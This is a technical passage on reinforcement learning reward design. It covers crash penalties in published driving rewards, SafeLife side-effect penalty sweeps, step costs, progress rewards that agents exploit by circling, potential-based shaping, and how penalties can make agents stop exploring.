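Designers can also divide the background into several tiers to mark progress towards the goal. All the rewards are then zero or negative, and each tier's reward must be below 1/(1 − γ) times that of the tier above. In one six-tier example, rewards run from 0 at the goal to about −17,000 in the tier that contains the start. At γ = 0.99, each tier's penalty must be more than 100 times that of the tier above, so if the goal gives 0 and the next tier −0.1, the lowest of six tiers must give less than −10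 million.

### How much a crash costs in published driving rewards

To judge whether a penalty is large enough, a designer has to compare it with the reward the agent earns before incurring it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found that seven of nine published reward functions ranked a drive that ends in a crash above staying parked. One of the seven, for a system called CIRL, subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle but adds the car's speed in kilometres per hour ten times a second. At 60 km/h, the car earns enough to offset the penalty in 0.17 seconds. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway gets 16,900, and a parked car gets 0. The penalty would have to be above 17,000 for the parked car to score higher.

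Another published reward function subtracts only 10 for a collision, but it is one of the two that passed the test. The car has to cross an intersection, losing 0.01 at each time step and gaining 1 for getting across. A successful crossing returns 0.8, a crash returns −10.1, and waiting until time runs out returns −1.

For the two functions that passed, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving is worth no more than staying parked. For the intersection, driving has the higher return even if the car crashes on 16% of its trips, or once every 0.11 km. The other function, from a project called LeTS-Drive, sets the penalty by the car's speed. The penalty is about 2,300 in their calculation, and the break-even rate is one collision every 1.02 km. They estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 have accidents about 2,000 times less often than that. The calculations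 assume route lengths and speeds and leave out discounting, but the gap is so large that even large errors from either source would not close it.

The same comparison gives the penalty needed to enforce a chosen safety standard, and that penalty doubles when the acceptable crash rate is halved. Suppose the intersection function should make driving worthwhile only for a car that goes at least about 2,000 km between collisions, roughly the estimated rate for the drunk teenagers. That distance is about 100,000 crossings. Each successful crossing is worth 1.8 more than waiting, so the crash penalty must be about 180,000 instead of 10.

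An agent at the start of training cannot meet such a standard. If it crashes on half its crossings, even the existing penalty of 10 makes waiting the better choice. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty for collisions and raising it to its full value as the car's driving improves. The corridor requires the opposite, because its break-even penalty falls as the agent becomes more skilled. The two cases differ because the corridor agent avoids the penalty by trying for the goal, while the driving agent risks the penalty whenever it tries. If the penalised behaviour can also happen by accident on the way to the goal, both effects apply, and the penalty must be large enough to deter the behaviour but small enough to keep the agent exploring.

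### A sweep of penalties in SafeLife

SafeLife is a collection of puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent either creates patterns in marked places or removes existing ones, and then walks to an exit. On the way it can easily wreck green patterns that have nothing to do with the task. SafeLife's developers penalised the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state, and cancelled the penalty if the agent restored the cell. They raised the penalty gradually to its full size during training, then tested the agents on 100 levels for each task, ten times per level.

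The table shows the average results on boards where nothing changed unless the agent disturbed it. A side-effect score of 0 means the green patterns were intact.

| Penalty per cell | Creating: task completed | Creating: side effects | Removing: task completed | Removing: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 0.35 | 76% | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.33 | 70% | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 42% | 0.21 | 70% | 0.19 |
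| 1.5 | 26% | 0.13 | 49% | 0.12 |
| 2.0 | 27% | 0.13 | 53% | 0.10 |

A penalty of 1.0 reduced side effects by 40% in the creation task and 30% in the removal task, and lowered task completion by six percentage points in both. Raising the penalty to 1.5 lowered completion by another 16 points in creation and 21 in removal. The average creation episode now lasted 980 of a possible 1,000 steps, so most agents were no longer reaching the exit. The small gains in task completion between 1.5 and 2.0 are well within the variation between levels.

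The developers judged 1.0 a good compromise for these two tasks, but it would have been far too large for a third. When the agent only had to find the exit, it succeeded 64% of the time without a penalty, 6.7% with a penalty of 0.1 and 3.4% with 0.2. Side effects rose from 0.62 to 0.65 and then 0.75. These navigation levels contained patterns that changed at random, so the agent incurred penalties for changes it hadn't caused. The same problem occurred in the removal task on boards that kept generating new cells. At a penalty of 0.5, the agent still completed 70% of its task, but it also destroyed the new patterns because that returned the board to its original state. A better side-effect detector would have helped more here than a different penalty size.

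Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports a separate sweep of SafeLife with more closely spaced penalties. On removal boards with random cells, the size of the penalty made little difference up to about 0.35. Above that, task performance and side effects both got worse at first, and the agents soon stopped doing the task. Side effects fell to almost nothing only once the agents had stopped, so no setting gave a good result on both. For the creation task, Weights & Biases combined task reward, speed and side effects into one score, and every agent in the sweep did worse than a dummy that took no actions.

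The company also varied the discount factor in the navigation task. It expected a higher value to help agents find distant exits, but the discount factor had only a weak effect on the overall score, much smaller than the penalty's. None of the agents reliably learned to walk through the robust, randomly changing patterns instead of the fragile ones. A designer who tries only two or three penalties could easily miss a collapse as abrupt as the one at 0.35, or mistake the low side effects beyond it for success.

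### What very large penalties do to learning

A penalty of 180,000 may be correct in theory and still produce a badly trained agent. The problem is its size relative to the other rewards, since, as Knox points out, multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are best.

Suppose an action normally leads to a return of 3.585, the value of the goal in the corridor, but one time in a hundred leads to an accident with a return of −100. Its average return is 2.55, so the agent should take it if the alternative is 0. Q-learning keeps an estimate of this value and moves it part of the way towards each new result. If it moves a tenth of the way, one accident lowers the estimate from 3.6 to −6.8, and it takes 11 normal results to bring it back above zero. But an agent that chooses the action with the highest estimate won't take this action again while the estimate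 is negative, except when it explores. With a penalty of 5, the same accident would only have lowered the estimate to 2.7.

In a neural network, a single accident can also disturb the value estimates of states far from where it happened, because the network uses many of the same weights for every state. Networks that estimate values usually learn by reducing the squared difference between the estimate and the result. The gradient, which determines how the weights change, is proportional to the difference itself, so an error of 100 produces a gradient a hundred times as large as an error of 1. In the intersection example, the network would need to be precise enough to distinguish success from waiting, which differ by only 1.8, a hundred-thousandth of the penalty.

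Methods that adjust the policy directly have a similar problem. REINFORCE weights each action by the return that followed it, so in a batch of 100 episodes, one return of −1,000 can outweigh 99 returns between 0 and 10. A common remedy is to subtract the batch's average return and divide by its standard deviation, which here is about 100. This prevents an enormous update, but it also shrinks a difference of 10 between two ordinary episodes to 0.1. The agent learns to avoid the accident but learns very little about the goal from that batch.

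Dividing all rewards by a fixed number has the same limitation. It brings the penalty into a range the network can handle but makes every other reward proportionally smaller.

Clipping the rewards changes their proportions, and so changes the problem the agent is solving. If the algorithm limits rewards in the corridor to between −1 and 1, the goal gives 1 instead of 10. The penalty needed to deter a competent agent from taking the one-off reward of 5 then rises from 1.03 to 4.60, because cutting the goal's reward tenfold has the same effect as cutting the chance of reaching it tenfold. A designer who had calculated 1.03 and added a small margin would see the agent go left and might wrongly conclude that it had failed to learn.

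Many algorithms instead leave the rewards alone and limit how much each error can change the estimate. A typical rule treats errors smaller than 1 normally and gives every larger error the same effect as an error of 1. This keeps training stable, but rare, large penalties then have almost no effect on the estimate. For the action with a one-in-a-hundred accident, the estimate settles at about 3.575 whether the accident costs 100 or 1,000. The true averages are 2.55 and −6.45, so in the second case the agent would keep taking an action it should avoid, and raising the penalty further would make no difference.

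## Choosing between penalties, step costs and rewards for progress

A designer can penalise the tempting behaviour, subtract a small cost at every step whatever the agent does, or reward each step towards the goal. The table shows what these changes do in the corridor, where a left-hand reward of 5 creates a specification problem and a left-hand reward of 3 creates a learning problem. The discount factor is 0.95.

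| Change to the training reward | Walking to the goal | Going left for 5 | Going left for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 4.51 | 2.71 |
| Penalty of 1.5 on the left-hand square | 3.59 | 3.16 | 1.35 |
| Cost of 0.1 for every step | 2.37 | 4.33 | 2.52 |
| Reward of 0.1 for every step to the right | 4.80 | 4.51 | 2.71 |

The penalty makes the goal the better choice in both cases, but gives the agent no information about the route. The step cost makes things worse, because the agent incurs it 20 times on the way to the goal and only twice on the way left. With a left-hand reward of 3, any step cost above 0.085 turns the learning problem into a specification problem. The reward for moving right fixes the specification problem if it exceeds about 0.08 a step. The agent receives this reward from its first correct move, but it can create new temptations.

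Step costs work better against temptations that take up time. An agent that stays on the left for a reward of 0.3 a step incurs the cost forever, whereas reaching the goal ends it, so a step cost above 0.27 makes the goal the better choice. For the detour with a reward of 1, the step cost must exceed 0.19. In both cases, the agent could also end the cost by ending the episode some other way, if the environment allows it.

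### How step costs speed up learning

Step costs can also help an agent find a distant goal. Earlier researchers had concluded that learning time was often exponential for agents that begin with no knowledge of their environment, unless the designer improved the algorithm. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a simple change to the task's rewards or to the agent's starting estimates is enough to avoid exponential learning time.

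*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) summarises a comparison between goal rewards and action penalties. A goal reward gives the agent 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, while an action penalty gives it −1 for every action until it reaches the goal. If Q-learning starts with all its estimates at zero, the time it needs under the goal reward can grow exponentially with the number of states. Under the action penalty, it grows at most in proportion to |A||S|², the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

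The difference arises before the first success. Under the goal reward, every action returns 0, so all estimates stay equal and the agent moves at random. Under the action penalty, the estimate for each action the agent tries falls below zero, while untried actions stay at zero. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore try a new one. In a later paper, *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons prove that changing the starting estimates also makes learning tractable.

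As with Devidze's theorem, the exponential figure is far too high for a chain where the agent can undo a wrong step. With 60 states, a random walk from one end to the other takes about 3,500 steps on average.

Sowerby and colleagues trained agents on a 60-state chain with a discount factor of 0.95. They compared reward functions by their action gap, the difference in value between the best action in a state and the second best. When the gap is large, small errors in the agent's value estimates are less likely to change which action it chooses.

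They also calculated a property of the rewards that they call the subjective discount. It is the lowest discount factor from which the intended policy remains the best all the way up to the task's actual discount factor. Rewards with a low subjective discount would lead even a short-sighted agent to the goal. They required an action gap of at least 0.01, so the goal reward alone has no subjective discount.

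| Rewards on the 60-state chain | Action gap | Subjective discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | 0.0024 | none |
| −1 for every step | 0.0485 | 0.9249 |
| Both | 0.0509 | 0.9238 |

These gaps match a calculation for the far end of the chain, where a wrong move wastes one step. The goal's reward, discounted over 59 steps, is worth 0.0485, and a one-step delay reduces that by 5%, or 0.0024. Under the step cost, the same delay adds another charge of 1, which is 0.0485 after discounting. As the gaps would suggest, agents trained with the step cost, with or without the goal reward, learned faster than agents trained with the goal reward alone.

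A larger goal reward would close the gap just as well. A penalty of 1 at each of n steps gives a return of −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95 this is 20γⁿ − 20, the return from a goal reward of 20 minus a constant. Sowerby and colleagues kept all rewards between −1 and 1, which ruled out a reward of 20. But the constant also makes untried actions look attractive, because it puts the true values below the agent's starting estimates of zero.

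In a separate experiment, Sowerby and colleagues generated about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and lava. Only 5,000 of them made the intended policy the best one, and learning speed varied widely among these. A low subjective discount reliably predicted fast learning. They then wrote a program to search for good rewards. It lowered the step cost from 0.04 to 0.022 and the goal reward from 1 to 0.61, and kept the lava penalty at 1. Over 100,000 steps, the agent rated the intended action highest 88,364 times, up from 83,666 with the original rewards.

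None of these tasks includes a tempting reward. In the corridor with a left-hand reward of 3, a step cost below 0.085 keeps the goal the best choice but leaves going left worth at least 2.55. After an agent has collected that reward a few times, its estimate for going left is above zero and its estimates for untried actions are not, so it keeps going left. A step cost drives an agent away from familiar behaviour only when that behaviour is worth less than zero. If the designer also penalises the left-hand square by more than 3, the step cost can do its work. (A penalty that the agent can avoid has a different effect on exploration from a cost that it can't.)

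### How progress rewards create new temptations

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and drive it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward whenever it headed towards the goal and lost nothing when it headed the other way. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

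Klassen's university slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), reproduce the fault in a short row of states with a reward of 100 at the end. Every step has a reward of −1, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip gives 1. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough will collect more than 100.

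Discounting limits this, so a reward of 0.1 a step is safe in the corridor. Above 1.14 a step, the agent's best strategy is to walk to the last square before the goal and pace back and forth forever. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of about 0.2 a step is enough to cause this.

#### Subgoals

Rewarding the agent at a few points along the route can fail in the same way. Sowerby and colleagues put a subgoal at every third state of their 60-state chain, where the goal gave 1 and ordinary states gave −1. When they gave all 19 subgoals the same reward, they settled on −0.7, only slightly better than an ordinary state. A calculation shows that even at −0.65, stepping back and forth over the first subgoal forever would be worth more than continuing to the goal, because it reaches a subgoal every two steps instead of every three.

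Even at −0.7, agents learned more slowly than with no subgoal rewards. The subjective discount was 0.9510, slightly above the task's actual discount factor, so the margin between going forward and going back was too small to meet the 0.01 requirement. When the subgoal rewards rose towards the goal, so that the next subgoal was always worth more than the one the agent had just reached, the subjective discount fell to 0.8232 and agents learned much faster.

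Sowerby and colleagues also gave every state its own reward, which lowered the subjective discount to 0.2128. All the rewards before the goal were negative, so that no state along the way was more attractive than finishing. Another set of per-state rewards, chosen for its tiny action gap, performed much worse.

#### Distance to the goal

Distance to the goal is a misleading measure of progress when the route first leads away from the goal. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (*Keeping Your Distance*, 2019) tested a reward of 1 if the agent ended the episode at the goal, and otherwise a penalty equal to its remaining distance. On a bent circular track, the agent got stuck at a point a short straight-line distance from the goal. In two mazes, agents trained on this reward with PPO, a widely used algorithm, never reached the goal.

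The goal still gave the highest reward, so the distance term had created a learning problem. Trott and colleagues corrected it by running pairs of attempts with the same start and goal. A failed attempt lost less reward if it ended far from where the other attempt ended. Training usually excluded the attempt that ended closer to the goal, unless it reached the goal, because its end point was likely to be a dead end. With this change, PPO found the goal in all five runs. The method needs no map of the dead ends, but the designer must be able to repeat the same start and goal.

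#### Progress judged by a model

If progress is hard to measure, a designer can have a model score it. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies the use of vision-language models, which process both images and text, for this purpose. The designer writes an instruction, and the model turns the instruction and the agent's behaviour into numerical representations. The more similar the two representations are, the larger the agent's reward.

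Huang and colleagues compared two reward models, Pixl2R and ELLM-, with DEIR, an exploration bonus for new observations, in three difficult environments with rare rewards. Their own method, BiMI, is designed to remove mistaken rewards. It gives a reward only once, when the similarity passes a high threshold, and reduces the reward for any instruction that the model detects too often.

| Added to the environment's reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
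|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM-, BiMI and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

On their own, both reward models did worse than no added reward in every environment, mainly because they rewarded behaviour that didn't fulfil the instruction (false positives). In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent had to fetch a key and leave the room, it received rewards even for falling off cliffs. The models also gave high scores to recordings played backwards and to instructions with "do not" added.

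Huang and colleagues compared two artificial reward models, one that missed some of the subgoals and one that gave a single reward of 0.1 at some irrelevant places. The irrelevant rewards did more damage. That fits the corridor, since a false reward gives the agent something to settle for instead of just leaving it without help, as a missing reward does. BiMI combined with DEIR clearly beat DEIR alone in Montezuma's Revenge, but only barely in Minigrid. In Crafter, both combinations scored below an agent with no added reward.

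### Potential-based shaping

The bicycle would have had nothing to gain from circling if driving away from the goal had cost as much as driving towards it earned. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from s to s′, the designer adds

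F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the training reward. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) reserves the word "shaping" for additions of this kind, because other changes to the reward may alter the best policy.

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and ends in s_T. After discounting, the added terms sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens at every later state, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). This total depends only on where the agent started, so no policy can increase it by taking a different route or going in circles.

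Klassen sets out a proof that also covers environments with chance. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the best policy. It equals the expected value of R + γ max Q(s′, a′), where R is the reward for the move and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

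This is the original equation with R + F in place of R and Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping therefore subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, which leaves their order unchanged. It also subtracts Φ(s) from the value of state s under any policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other form of shaping guarantees that optimal policies stay optimal.

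A designer can also build a potential from subgoals. Klassen describes a grid where the agent has to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. One potential is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. Collecting a flag raises the potential, but returning to its square doesn't raise it again.

#### The condition at the end of an episode

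Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, including when training cuts it off after a fixed number of steps. Otherwise the agent keeps its final potential and can earn more reward by finishing in one place than in another. With Trott and colleagues' distance reward, for example, the agent kept the benefit of ending near the goal without reaching it.

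Sometimes the designer wants the final score to count. SafeLife's developers penalised the agent for changed cells and cancelled the penalty for any cell it restored, which works much like a potential based on the number of changed cells. The penalty could discourage damage only because they did not also cancel what remained of it when the episode ended.

#### Shaping the corridor

In the corridor, a designer who knows where the goal is can use the potential Φ = 10γⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of steps left to the goal. The square next to the goal has a potential of 10, the one before it 9.5 and the start 3.77. Both ends of the corridor have a potential of zero because the episode ends there.

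With this potential, every correct step gives a total reward of exactly 0, including the last, where the goal's reward of 10 cancels the 10 in potential that the agent loses by leaving the square before it. The first step left from the start gives −0.37. If the left-hand reward is 3, the second step left gives 3 − 3.58 = −0.58. This makes the learning problem easy, because the agent no longer has to reach the goal to learn which direction is better.

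If the left-hand reward is 5, the second step left gives 5 − 3.58 = 1.42, which more than makes up for the loss on the first. Without shaping, going left returns 4.51 and going to the goal returns 3.59. Shaping lowers both returns by 3.585, to 0.93 and 0, so the agent still goes left and may learn to do so faster. No choice of potential can fix this, because the problem is in the reward specification.

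A penalty on the left-hand square changes which policy is best. With shaping and a penalty of 1.5, going left is worth −0.43 and going to the goal is still worth 0. The designer can use the penalty to correct the specification and the potential to help the agent learn the route. Including the penalty in the potential would not work, because the agent would get it back later.

Here too, the potential must be zero where the episode ends. Suppose the designer forgets this for the left-hand square and uses the formula, which gives 3.41. With a left-hand reward of 3 and no penalty, going left is then worth 2.04 and going to the goal is worth 0, so the mistake creates a specification problem that did not exist before.

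### Potential-based shaping in recent deep learning

The guarantee covers the best policy but not how long an agent takes to find it. Müller and Kudenko cite an earlier result that a fixed potential Φ has the same effect on Q-learning as adding Φ to its starting estimates. A potential that works well with one set of starting estimates may therefore work badly with another. In a 25-by-25 grid, they used the true value of each state as the potential, which should be the best possible guidance. Agents whose estimates started at 0 learned quickly, but those whose estimates started at 1 or −1 did not learn the route within 100,000 steps.

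Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant K to the potential of every non-terminal state, which changes the reward for each ordinary step by (γ − 1)K. With a step cost of 1 and γ = 0.95, setting K = −20 adds 1 to each of these rewards and cancels the cost. Initial value estimates of zero then suit the shaped rewards, and the best policy stays the same.

The shift also makes endings more attractive at first. Ordinary states now have a potential of around −20 and final states have 0, so any ending brings a shaping reward of about 20. In a grid with step costs, some agents learned the route very quickly, but others kept returning to squares where the time limit had cut off earlier episodes. In theory, enough exploration would correct this, but these agents didn't recover within the 250,000 steps of training.

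Müller and Kudenko tested the shift on two standard control tasks using DQN, an algorithm that trains a neural network. In Mountain Car, a car must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill, and the agent loses 1 at every step. With speed as the potential, the agents learned the best policies when the shift exactly cancelled this step cost. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright. Performance stayed close to zero with shifts that increased the reward, but agents given shaping with no shift, or with a shift that decreased it, learned faster than agents without shaping.

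Long routes create another difficulty. If all potentials are positive, the shaping reward for a step forward is positive only if the potential rises by more than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. Suppose a goal is 1,000 steps away, the potential rises evenly from 0 to 1 along the route, and γ = 0.99. Each step raises the potential by 0.001, so after about a tenth of the route every correct step brings a negative shaping reward. A step back would bring a more negative one, so the actions are still ranked correctly, but an agent whose value estimates start at zero is discouraged each time it makes progress.

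Müller and Kudenko use a potential that grows exponentially, so the required rise is the same everywhere. With their base of 32 and γ = 0.99, each step must cover at least 0.29% of the original scale, so a route can have at most about 345 equal steps. A longer route would need a larger base, a higher discount factor or fewer, longer actions.

#### Learning the potential

Designers often can't write a good potential by hand. *APF+* (2025) aims to have the agent learn one for complex games from the data it collects in training. *Reward-Zero* (2026) cautions that many learned reward signals change during training or depend on learned representations, which can break the assumptions behind the guarantee. The guarantee still holds for a potential that changes over time, as long as the value the agent loses on leaving a state equals the value it gained on entering, so that the terms cancel.

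In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) learned a potential from a vision-language model's judgements. The model compares pairs of images and picks the one closer to a goal described in words, such as opening a drawer. Müller and Kudenko trained a second network on these choices to score single images. They used its scores as the potential and kept them below 0.9, because reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. Whenever this network changed, they recalculated the shaping rewards for all stored experience.

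They compared this with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses such scores directly as rewards, and with agents that received only the goal's reward. The five tasks involved a simulated robot arm, and each method had five training runs. Adding the scores directly helped in two tasks and interfered with learning in the other three. Using them as a potential improved on the goal's reward alone in all five tasks, and outperformed a detailed reward function written by people in one of them, pressing a button.

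The models' judgements were unreliable, with accuracy ranging from 48% to 75% across seven tasks. Always choosing the same side would have scored 49.5%. One model chose the second image at least 80% of the time in all four tasks that used it. Potential-based shaping still helped slightly in the two tasks where accuracy was no better than chance.

Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with an artificial judge of known accuracy and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level to open a door. Agents trained with mostly wrong judgements tended to start more slowly than agents with no shaping. But even agents given only wrong judgements learned the task and eventually did better than the unshaped agents, perhaps because the shaping made them explore more. The robot tasks had no competing reward that could keep an agent away from the goal. In the corridor, however, a potential with the order reversed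 would lead an agent straight to the left-hand square.

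## Keeping the agent exploring under penalties

A penalty can guide an agent only while the agent keeps trying. Early in training, most attempts at a distant goal fail. If those attempts also incur penalties, the agent may learn that doing nothing is better. Once it stops trying, it no longer gathers the data that could correct that lesson.

### How the agent stops trying

Suppose the goal gives a reward of 10 without discounting, and an attempt succeeds one time in ten. Each attempt also incurs three accidental penalties of size p, because the agent is still clumsy and strays into the penalised behaviour. The average return from an attempt is

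0.1 × 10 − 3p = 1 − 3p.

Waiting returns 0, so trying is better only if the penalty p is below 0.33. This limit depends on the agent's skill. For an agent that succeeds one time in a hundred, it is 0.033.

A penalty below the limit can still stop a learning agent from trying, because the agent has to estimate the average return from its own attempts. With p = 0.2, an attempt is worth 0.4 on average, but nine attempts in ten fail and return −0.6. If Q-learning treats a whole attempt as one action, starts with an estimate of 0 and moves it a tenth of the way towards each result, one failure lowers the estimate to −0.06. The estimate for waiting is still 0, so the agent now prefers to wait. Nine agents in ten would prefer to wait after a single attempt. Their estimate for waiting is correct, but their estimate for trying is too low, and only further attempts could raise it.

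Random exploration seldom gets such an agent moving again. If it picks a random action on 5% of its steps, it will sometimes leave its safe square but usually return on the next step, so it rarely takes the many exploratory steps in a row that a long route requires.

A small increase in exploration can lower an agent's reward. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) examines an agent that explores at a fixed rate while a larger reward lies some distance away. Except in extreme cases, its expected discounted reward has two local peaks, one at no exploration and one at an intermediate rate. A designer who started at zero and raised the rate slightly would see the reward fall and might never reach the second peak.

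### Pitfall!

The Atari game Pitfall! is a well-known case of this failure. It has only 32 positive rewards spread over 255 rooms, and many actions lose the player a few points. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) reported that random play in Pitfall! and another Atari game, Tennis, is more likely to earn negative rewards than positive ones, and many simpler agents therefore learned to stay put. *Go-Explore* (2019) still described the usual Pitfall! agent as standing in place or moving back and forth near the start.

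Pitfall! doesn't show how much of this is due to the penalties, because its positive rewards are so rare that an agent might fail to find them even if mistakes weren't penalized.

### A controlled test in MysteryPath

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained the same agents on the same task with and without a small penalty. The task, MysteryPath, is a grid with an invisible path from a fixed start to a visible goal. If the agent steps off the path, it falls and returns to the start. The path stays the same within an episode but changes between episodes, so the agent has to find it by trial and error and remember which squares were safe.

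Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps. In the penalty version, each step off the path carries a penalty of 1/128, or about 0.008. An agent that fell off the path on every step of an episode would lose only as much as it could gain by reaching the goal.

The researchers compared five neural networks with different kinds of memory and one with no memory, training each with PPO in ten separate runs of 20 million steps. Of the networks with memory, GRU and LSTM are long-established designs, while RetNet, GatedDeltaNet and Mamba-2 are newer.

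They also tested two exploration bonuses. E3B gives a reward at every step, and a larger one when the agent's observation differs from those earlier in the episode. NovelD gives a reward only the first time the agent makes an observation in an episode, and only if that observation is sufficiently unfamiliar compared with the previous one. The table shows how often the agents reached the goal, averaged over the last fifth of training.

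| Network | No penalty, no bonus | No penalty, E3B | Penalty, no bonus | Penalty, E3B | Penalty, NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

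Without a bonus, the penalty reduced success to zero in all six networks. With either bonus, the five networks with memory did about as well as they had with the same bonus and no penalty. The bonuses barely helped the network without memory, because it could not remember the safe squares it found.

Malegaonkar and colleagues argue that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged because the agent can avoid falling. This is strictly true only for an agent that already knows the path. Even GatedDeltaNet with a bonus fell about seven times an episode, for a total penalty of about 0.05. But it reached the goal in more than half the episodes, so trying was still far better than waiting.

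The agents without a bonus stopped falling and spent all 128 steps on known safe squares. They still chose fairly randomly among safe moves, so a designer who tracked only the policy's randomness, a common check on exploration, would not have noticed that they had stopped exploring.

A penalty of 0.008 per fall is small compared with the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, but it adds up over many falls. With E3B, the GRU agent fell 14 times an episode, for a total penalty of 0.11. Ignoring discounting, an agent that falls this often has to reach the goal in at least 11% of its episodes for trying to be worthwhile. Without a penalty or a bonus, the agents reached it in only 6% to 20% of episodes even at the end of training, so many of them were probably below 11% early on.

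#### Why the bonuses worked

E3B's average bonus per step was 2.6 times the penalty for one fall, while NovelD's was only 0.3 times the penalty. Because both restored success, Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus doesn't have to outweigh the penalty. But NovelD's average is misleading because the method rewards only first visits. If one step in ten is a first visit, each bonus is about three times the penalty. The experiment shows that a small average bonus can be enough, but not that the bonus was smaller than the penalty when the agent tried something new.

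Malegaonkar and colleagues also report that the agents without a bonus never reached the goal, while those with one first reached it within a few thousand steps. They recorded these times for three runs each of GRU and GatedDeltaNet. But 11 of the 12 first successes with a bonus came before the training program first updated the agent, at 8,192 steps. A bonus cannot affect behaviour before the first update, so the agents without one should have been just as likely to reach the goal in that period. Unless the log counts something other than steps, some of the agents that stopped trying may have reached the goal early and stopped anyway.

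#### A tiny temptation and a task that did not collapse

In another version, the researchers replaced the penalty with a distractor, a reward of about 0.0008 each time the agent re-entered a square it had already visited. Even if the agent collected this reward forever, the discounted total would be only 0.156, compared with 1 for reaching the goal. Without a bonus, the five networks with memory succeeded in only 2% to 7% of episodes. With the E3B bonus, RetNet's success rate recovered to 55% and GatedDeltaNet's to 62%. Each distractor reward was less than a thousandth of the goal reward, but the distractor had almost the same effect as the penalty because the agent could collect it immediately and without risk.

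A similar penalty did not cause performance to collapse on a second task, MemoryS13. The agent looks at an object near the start, walks along a corridor and picks the matching object at a junction. Each move carries a penalty of 1/845. Without a bonus, GRU, LSTM and RetNet succeeded about half the time both with and without the penalty, which is what guessing would achieve. The penalty lowered GatedDeltaNet's success rate from 0.76 to 0.68 and Mamba-2's from 0.86 to 0.79, but the runs varied too much for either drop to be strong evidence of an effect.

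The difference may arise because guesses succeed so often in MemoryS13. An agent that remembers nothing still earns 0.5 on average at the junction, enough to offset the penalties for about 420 moves, whereas in MysteryPath such an agent almost never reaches the goal. Malegaonkar and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the lack of a penalty-free place to wait in MemoryS13. This is less likely because their appendix mentions a "done" action that carries no penalty, so an agent could wait there too.

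### Costs that the agent cannot avoid

These results are compatible with the earlier finding by Koenig and Simmons that a penalty for every step speeds up learning. A penalty for every step also lowers the value of waiting, whereas a penalty for falling leaves it at 0.

A step cost can therefore offset some of the harm from an avoidable penalty. In the example at the start of this section, suppose that a successful attempt takes 20 steps and every other episode lasts 100. If each step costs c, trying beats waiting when

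1 + 8c − 3p > 0.

With c = 0.1, the upper limit on p rises from 0.33 to 0.6. The term 8c appears because one attempt in ten succeeds and saves the agent 80 steps, an average of 8 steps per attempt.

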